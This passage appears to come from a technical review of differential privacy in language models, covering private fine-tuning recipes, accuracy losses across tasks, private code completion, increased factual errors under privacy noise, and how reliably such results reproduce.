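No one learned these details from the models either. The attacker already had the full text and learned at most that it was in the training data. Vu and colleagues describe their count as more a risk assessment than a strict evaluation, and say that proving their claim would require an attack that uses the connections between sentences.

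In the instructions published with their code, Vu and colleagues classify a model as vulnerable if the attacker's advantage exceeds 0.5. This threshold is lenient because, with a negligible δ, a correct guarantee of ε = 1 limits the advantage to 0.46. An attack with an advantage between 0.46 and 0.5 could therefore disprove the guarantee, and the model would still pass.

The better argument for document-level privacy is that the guarantee covers the whole conversation. The experiments mainly show how much data document-level privacy requires, and a few hundred conversations were not enough.

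### Other approaches, and work since 2024

In 2021, before DP-NMT, Jianzong Wang and colleagues added Laplace noise to the parameters of a federated translation system. Other federated translation projects of the time used no differential privacy. Igamberdiev and colleagues found no earlier study that trained a translation model with DP-SGD.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the DP-NMT comparison or privately fine-tuned a current language model for translation. The published scores therefore come from small models that were already old in 2024, and today's models might do much better.

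Abbasi Tadi, Alhadidi and Rueda (*Trustformer*, 2025) trained a Russian–English model across three clients with 20,000 sentence pairs each. Each client groups similar rows of weights and sends the server the average of each group instead of all its weights. The method adds no noise and has no differential privacy guarantee, although Abbasi Tadi et al. say it prevents leakage. The most accurate version has nine groups for every ten rows, so many of the averages are probably single rows.

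The paper compares this method with differentially private ones at ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, and finds that one of the differentially private methods translates about as well. That result is hard to believe if the unit of privacy is a client, as is usual for these methods, because hiding one client among three would take a noise vector tens of thousands of times as long as the largest permitted update. If the unit is a sentence pair, δ is far too large by the usual rule, at about 60 times one divided by the number of pairs.

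In *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, Luque, López and Sant (2026) study the related task of speech recognition, using a noise multiplier of only 0.1.

Shao and colleagues aim to protect the text that users submit for translation. Their system replaces names, places, organisations, dates and quantities before the text leaves the user's network, translates those items separately, and puts them back afterwards. They measure leakage by averaging the share of private words in the text sent out and the share in the translation that comes back. They also had annotators mark the private terms in three Chinese–English test sets, two of news and one of financial reports. The method offers no mathematical guarantee, and a sentence can reveal a secret without naming anyone. But it would have reduced the exposure in a case like Statoil's, which private training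 could not have done.

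## What does privacy cost in other language tasks, and how much does a public model recover?

Private training usually reduces accuracy much less when a model has already learned the language from public text and needs the private data only to adapt to a task. Researchers established this in 2021, when experiments by Li and colleagues and by Yu, Naik and colleagues (*Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, 2021) came within a few points of non-private accuracy. Before then, according to Li and colleagues, privately trained language models had mostly been far less accurate than ordinary ones or had privacy guarantees too weak to be meaningful.

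Both groups fine-tuned RoBERTa, a family of models from 2019, on the sentence-inference test MNLI. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing is right about a third of the time.

| Model | What training changed | ε | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | Everything | No privacy | 90.2% |
| | Adapters (Yu) | 6.7 | 87.8% |
| | Everything (Li) | 8 | 87.0% |
| | Everything (Li) | 3 | 86.4% |
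| RoBERTa-Base | Everything | No privacy | 87.6% |
| | Adapters (Yu) | 6.7 | 83.5% |
| | Everything (Yu) | 6.7 | 53.1% |

These models are long outdated, but the recipe behind the results is still the usual starting point.

### The recipe for private fine-tuning

Li and colleagues found that the usual settings for fine-tuning work badly with privacy noise. They recommend:

- **Large batches**, which lower the noise-batch ratio.
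- **High learning rates.** For a fixed number of passes through the data, larger batches mean fewer updates, so each update has to move the model further.
- **A small clipping norm.** The noise grows in proportion to the clipping norm, so a norm far above the typical gradient length adds noise without preserving any more of the signal. The best models came from runs that clipped almost every gradient.
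- **A task that resembles pretraining.** To classify a film review, the model fills the blank in "It is ___" after the review, and the program compares the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible". This avoids adding a new, untrained layer to the model, and it raised accuracy on a sentiment test by 3 to 5 points.

Yu and colleagues instead froze the pretrained model and trained adapters with about 1% as many parameters. The noise therefore can't change the pretrained weights, which contain most of what the model learned. They used batches of 2,000 and a clipping norm of 10, which suggests that the right norm depends on the gradients and isn't always small.

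Adapters also save memory, but accuracy doesn't depend on them. After seeing Li's results, Yu and colleagues attributed the 53.1% in the table to poor settings and low-precision arithmetic. It had seemed to show that noise overwhelms a model when training changes every parameter. Li's settings also improved Yu's adapter results by about a point.

Training only a few parameters does not guarantee good results under privacy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 at ε = 8 to write restaurant descriptions from tables of facts. The BLEU score was 63.2 when they trained the whole model and 63.4 with LoRA adapters. Prefix-tuning, which trains extra vectors placed before the text, scored only 49.3, compared with 68.8 without privacy.

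Public pretraining made a much larger difference. At ε = 8, GPT-2 scored 24.2 when it started from random parameters, 39 points lower than when it started from the public model. Pretraining helped much less on this task without privacy, where the pretrained GPT-2 scored 69.5 and an older network with no pretraining scored about 65.

Larger pretrained models also lost less accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' tests, private fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MNLI by 4.1 points for RoBERTa-Base and 2.4 for RoBERTa-Large. The scaling laws for private pretraining favour small models, but in pretraining the model has to learn everything from noisy gradients, whereas a fine-tuned model has already gained the benefits of its size from non-private training. In 2021 it was still an open question why the noise in so many extra coordinates does so little harm. One hypothesis is that fine-tuning needs to move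 a model in only a few directions, and in fewer as the model gets larger.

The ε values in the table are less certain than the accuracies. Both groups calculated them for Poisson sampling, but Li's code shuffled the data, which led to the large gap on MNLI that Annamalai and colleagues measured. The 2024 journal version of *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* discloses in a footnote that Yu's code shuffled too, and calls the result a "mild discrepancy". For Yu's MNLI settings (a noise multiplier of 0.65, 20 epochs and δ = 10⁻⁶), the fixed-order calculation guarantees only an ε of about 56. The true ε may be much lower, but nobody has proved that it is as low as the reported 6.7.

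### Which tasks lose the most?

In *One size does not fit all*, Senge, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2021) compared five kinds of task on seven datasets, at ε values of 1, 2 and 5. They tried training different parts of BERT, also an older model.

No approach worked best on every task. At ε = 1, training nearly all of BERT on film reviews produced a model that called almost every review negative, while a small network trained on the output of a frozen BERT classified 86% of reviews correctly. Training nearly all of BERT worked better on a sentence-inference task similar to MNLI. It gave 77% accuracy, while training only the top two layers gave 35%, about the same as guessing.

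In question answering, every private model scored about 0.5 at all three values of ε. The models had learned to answer "unanswerable" almost every time, which was correct for half the questions.

A similar shortcut hid the loss from privacy in named-entity recognition, the task of labelling the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Most words aren't part of a name, so a small private network at ε = 1 reached 81% accuracy by labelling nearly every word as not part of one. Its macro-F1 score, which counts both missed and false names and gives every label equal weight, was only 0.20. A 2021 study had reported almost no loss from privacy on the same dataset because it relied on accuracy.

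BERT learned the task better, but very unevenly. The dataset's labels also mark whether a word begins or continues a name, and the training and test files appear to follow different conventions for this. The table therefore counts only whether BERT chose the right type of name, using the confusion matrices that Senge and colleagues published:

| Type of name | Words in the training data | Right type, no privacy | Right type, ε = 1 |
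|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 11,128 | 98% | 94% |
| Organisation | 10,025 | 92% | 50% |
| Location | 8,297 | 93% | 85% |
| Miscellaneous | 4,593 | 86% | 0% |

The private model never used the rarest type, and labelled most miscellaneous names as locations.

Labels with similar numbers of training examples can have very different accuracy under private training. In a collection of English web text, the training data had 12,343 auxiliary verbs and 12,477 adjectives, but at ε = 1, BERT's F1 score was 0.69 for auxiliaries and 0.03 for adjectives. Auxiliaries are a few words, such as "is" and "have", that recur often, while most individual adjectives are uncommon. Numerals, with about 4,000 training examples, had an F1 score of zero.

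Clipping helps explain these losses. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 examples in a batch have a rare label and 500 have a common one. If C is the clipping norm, the rare examples can change the gradient sum by at most 5C and the common ones by up to 500C, while the noise is the same for both. In ordinary training, examples that the model gets badly wrong tend to have large gradients, which partly makes up for their small number, but clipping removes that advantage.

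The same mechanism can harm minority groups. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that private training widened existing gaps in accuracy, for example between lighter and darker faces in an image classifier. In 2024, Hansen and colleagues found that private training widened gaps between groups under ordinary training objectives but narrowed them when training aimed to improve the worst-performing group.

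Senge and colleagues used batches of at most 32 examples, whereas Li recommends large batches, and they tuned the learning rate only at ε = 1. Better settings would probably have avoided some of the failures, but rare examples would still be at a disadvantage because the limit on each example's influence is the same at any batch size.

### Private code completion

More recent studies use larger models and compare the private model with the public one it started from as well as with a non-private one. This makes it possible to calculate how much of the benefit of fine-tuning survives:

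share kept = (private score − public score) / (non-private score − public score).

Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, fine-tuned Mellum, a code model with four billion parameters, on internal code from the software company JetBrains. The model suggests code in the programming language Kotlin, based on what comes before and after a gap. At ε ≈ 30, it scored as follows:

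| Measure | Public model | Private | Non-private | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChrF++ (overlap with the real code) | 69.3 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 92% |
| Rating by a language model | 0.676 | 0.730 | 0.753 | 70% |
| Longest run of matching lines | 0.532 | 0.613 | 0.643 | 73% |

Grigorenko and colleagues describe the differences between the private and non-private models as statistically insignificant. That is plausible for ChrF++, but the other two differences are several times larger than the reported margins of error. Privacy made the results worse, though the private model kept most of the improvement.

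The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because the non-private model trained on 8 million examples and the private one on 80,000. The researchers stopped training the private model when it had used up its privacy budget. With equal amounts of data, the gap could be smaller or larger.

The difference in data also complicates the privacy results. The researchers ran an attack that scores pieces of code by how likely they are to have been in the training data. Given one piece from the training data and one from outside it, the attack ranked them correctly 90% of the time for the non-private model and 61% for the private one. Some of that improvement may come from the private model having trained on a hundredth of the data. Training a model without noise on the same 80,000 examples would show how much.

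The formal guarantee is weak in any case. At ε = 30, it allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of about ten trillion. The paper doesn't state δ, and its ε appears to leave out the privacy lost in tuning hyperparameters. The result gives some evidence that a little noise can make one attack less effective, but less evidence that private training can protect a developer's code at a meaningful ε.

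### Learning new facts

Private fine-tuning kept much less of the benefit when the model had to learn facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh and her co-authors fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open model whose training text ends in 2020. They used 124 Wikipedia articles about AI and 231 about science that the model could not have seen, mixed with 20,000 others. The model then wrote an article for each title.

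They measured accuracy with FactScore. A language model splits the generated article into single claims and checks each one against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports.

| Articles | Before fine-tuning | No privacy | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, about AI | 32.9 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| New, about science | 52.1 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 53.5 |
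| Older, not used in fine-tuning | 29.7 | 30.4 | 29.5 | 30.6 |

At ε = 16, the private model kept about 19% of the improvement on AI and 38% on science. At ε = 8, it kept about 35% on science and did slightly worse on AI than before fine-tuning, though a difference that small may be due to chance. GPT-J's original training data probably covered many of the scientific concepts, but it did not cover most of the AI products. The last row shows no sign that privacy noise damaged older knowledge.

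These shares are rough. The 95% confidence interval for each AI average spans about nine points, and when the researchers compared results by topic, the AI difference between ε = 16 and no privacy was not statistically significant. The training settings also differed greatly, with batches of 4,096 for the private models and 8 for the non-private one, so the non-private model made about 500 times as many updates per pass through the data. A run with the private settings but no noise would show how much of the loss comes from privacy itself.

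Human raters also scored the private model lower. Graduate students in computer science checked claims from 30 pairs of articles about AI, comparing the non-private model with the one at ε = 16. Among articles with higher FactScores, the average correctness rating fell from 0.51 without privacy to 0.43 with it, and the share of claims that the source supported fell from 0.54 to 0.32. Among those with lower FactScores, correctness barely changed, but support fell from 0.19 to 0.09. The students agreed with one another much more than with the automated checker, so individual FactScores may be unreliable.

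The non-private model also made many errors, and more than 60% of its claims about AI had no support. The private models sometimes made cruder mistakes. For example, the non-private model correctly identified AlphaEvolve, an AI coding system from Google, as an AI model but made up a use for it in chemistry. Both private models described it as a video game and repeated the same made-up details across attempts.

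### The same test on VaultGemma

VaultGemma, which had privacy protection throughout pretraining, also made more factual errors than comparable models:

| Model | AI | Science | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scored well below both Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mixture of data but is about twice the size, and Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but trained on different data. On science it only matched GPT-2, which is older than the articles and so can't have trained on them. VaultGemma probably did, but it seems to have learned little from them that helped with this test.

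### Why do private models invent facts?

A private model can't learn a fact that appears in only one text without breaking its privacy guarantee, so some loss of knowledge is intended. A model that hasn't learned a fact could leave it out instead of making something up, but *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* suggests that the noise added in training makes the model more likely to make things up, because it spreads probability more evenly across possible next words.

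One way to measure flatness is the effective vocabulary size, e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p and p is the probability of each possible next token. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 90% and ten wrong ones 1% each. The effective vocabulary size is 1.7. If the right token's probability falls to 60% and each wrong token's rises to 4%, it is 4.9. The right token is still the most likely, but a model that samples tokens according to these probabilities will now choose a wrong one 40% of the time.

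The private models had flatter predictions on both old and new articles, and the flattening increased at smaller ε. It did little harm on old articles, probably because the order of the likely tokens changed less there than on new ones. For each model, the researchers took the smallest set of tokens that held 90% of the probability, then compared the private and non-private sets. At ε = 16, the sets overlapped by 71% on old articles and 62% on new ones. The evidence is consistent with the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove that flattening caused the errors.

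Another test of the idea used a much simpler model of statements that link a person, a food and a place. Of 25,000 possible combinations, 2,000 were true. The model learned by counting which words followed which, and adding more noise to those counts steadily raised the share of false statements. Noise gives some weight to pairs of words that never occurred together, so the model starts to combine them.

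### How often must a fact appear?

To find out how often a fact must be repeated for a privately trained model to learn it, the researchers invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 epochs. Without privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch, or 900 times in total. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch. Learning was even harder when training started from random parameters.

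These thresholds don't apply directly to larger runs. The experiment used only five facts at each of six frequencies, or 580 fact sentences per epoch. With millions of examples, engineers could use much larger batches with less noise relative to the signal, and a private model might need fewer repetitions. The basic pattern should still hold, because the guarantee is weaker for a group of copies than for one.

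The paper also tested a published method that adds less noise to parameters rated as important. The method did not consistently improve accuracy, and its privacy proof appears to be wrong. The proof relies on an average of the noise across all parameters, but an observer can look at the parameters with the least noise. The method also uses the private gradients to select the important parameters, without accounting for what that selection reveals.

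### Why perplexity hid the problem

Researchers often judge private language models by perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in a text. Most of those tokens reflect grammar and common phrasing rather than facts.

Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and one of them is a date. If the model assigns each correct token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If the probability of the correct date then drops to 0.05 while that of the other 19 tokens rises to 0.57, the perplexity falls slightly, to 1.98. The model looks better even though it is ten times less likely to give the right date.

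In the GPT-J experiments, text from the private models often had a lower perplexity than text from the non-private one, despite containing more errors. Perplexity measures how predictable text is, so a fluent article that wrongly describes AlphaEvolve as a video game can still have a low perplexity. Researchers studying private fine-tuning therefore need to check facts in the generated text directly if users will rely on them.

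### The quality of the writing

The text can also get worse. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (Çano and Habernal, 2025) found that private models tend to produce shorter texts. Ngong, Near and Mireshghallah (2025) found that privacy harmed grammar, fluency and coherence. The effect on length was small in the GPT-J experiments, where articles about science averaged 89 words without privacy and 79 at ε = 8.

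In short conversations, the loss of quality may be hard to notice. Li and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT, a chat model based on GPT-2, and had people rate its replies. The average rating was 3.26 without privacy, 3.09 at ε = 8 and 2.82 at ε = 3. Replies written by people averaged 3.74. The margins of error were about 0.26, so only the drop at ε = 3 is reasonably clear.

### Is public text free to use?

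All the fine-tuning results above depend on a model trained on public text without privacy protection. In a 2024 position paper, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to treating this text as free of privacy concerns. People post personal information without expecting it to end up in a language model, and other people post such information about them without permission. Like VaultGemma's developers, they object to calling the finished model "private", and they say this label could also weaken trust in differential privacy.

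The privacy guarantee for the fine-tuning data holds for any starting model, provided that nobody used the private data to build or choose that model. But the guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining text, so if an email is in both the public and the private data, private fine-tuning can't undo its earlier exposure.

Yu and colleagues argue that when a model is already public, any loss of privacy from its pretraining has already happened. This is a fair reason to fine-tune an existing model, but it doesn't justify collecting personal text to train the next one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that web text may contain sensitive information and recommend building more carefully selected public datasets. An organisation could also start from VaultGemma, though its benchmark scores are much lower.

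Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also question whether the usual benchmarks show what public pretraining can do for sensitive data. Many benchmarks, including the Europarl speeches in the translation experiments, come from the web or closely resemble text on it, while hospital notes and internal emails may not. The GPT-J results support this concern, because private fine-tuning helped less with AI products that were new to the model than with more familiar science. Mellum, by contrast, was already specialised for Kotlin before it was trained on any private code, so results like these may not carry over to private text that is unlike anything in the public data.

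Their remaining objection is that the largest pretrained models are too big to run on most people's own devices, so using one means sending private text to another company, as with online translators.

### Protecting the output instead

If users see only a model's output, its owner can add noise to the output instead of during training. Earlier methods of this kind use some of the privacy budget on every token. To stay within a fixed budget over a long text, they must rely more and more on the public model, which reduces the benefit of the private data.

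Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, try to avoid this by adding noise only where it is needed:

1. Make 128 overlapping selections from the private data, with each record in exactly half of them.
2. Train an adapter for each selection on the same frozen public model.
3. Secretly choose one selection as the real one.
4. For each new token, let all 128 adapters vote.
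5. Add noise to the real adapter's vote according to how much the adapters disagree, and release the winning token. If they all agree, the token reveals nothing about which selection is real and needs no noise.

With GPT-2 small and Wikipedia text, the method kept 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning. Each token may reveal at most 2⁻³² units of information about the secret selection of records, so a million tokens reveal at most 0.00023 units. An attacker needs about 2(p − ½)² units to guess correctly with probability p whether a record was selected, so after a million tokens p is at most 51.08%.

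This guarantee differs from differential privacy. It depends on a selection being made at random, and it limits what an attacker can infer about that selection, not what the model may write. In one test, the system kept producing a memorised planted sentence at almost the same rate whether or not the real adapter had trained on it. The attacker learned nothing about the selection but could still read the sentence. The method is therefore a poor substitute for private training if the aim is to keep the text itself from appearing.

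### Do the results reproduce?

Private training is unusually easy to misjudge from a single run, because the added noise makes scores vary more. If two equally good methods each have a standard deviation of one point between runs, one will appear to beat the other by more than a point in almost half of single-run comparisons.

Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, repeated the experiments for 11 methods that their inventors had presented as the best available. Under the original conditions, their results were consistent with all 11 papers. With other datasets or models, only seven methods fully delivered the claimed improvement. The papers on the other four had weaknesses such as reporting one run, testing on few tasks, or changing several things at once without checking which one helped.

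They recommend running each method several times alongside its baseline and using a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. They also report Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, because a statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter.

The study covered only image tasks, so it gives no failure rate for language models. The central finding of 2021 has better support than most because two groups reached similar accuracy on MNLI with different code and methods. The later results on code completion and factual errors each come from one group and have not yet had a comparable independent test.
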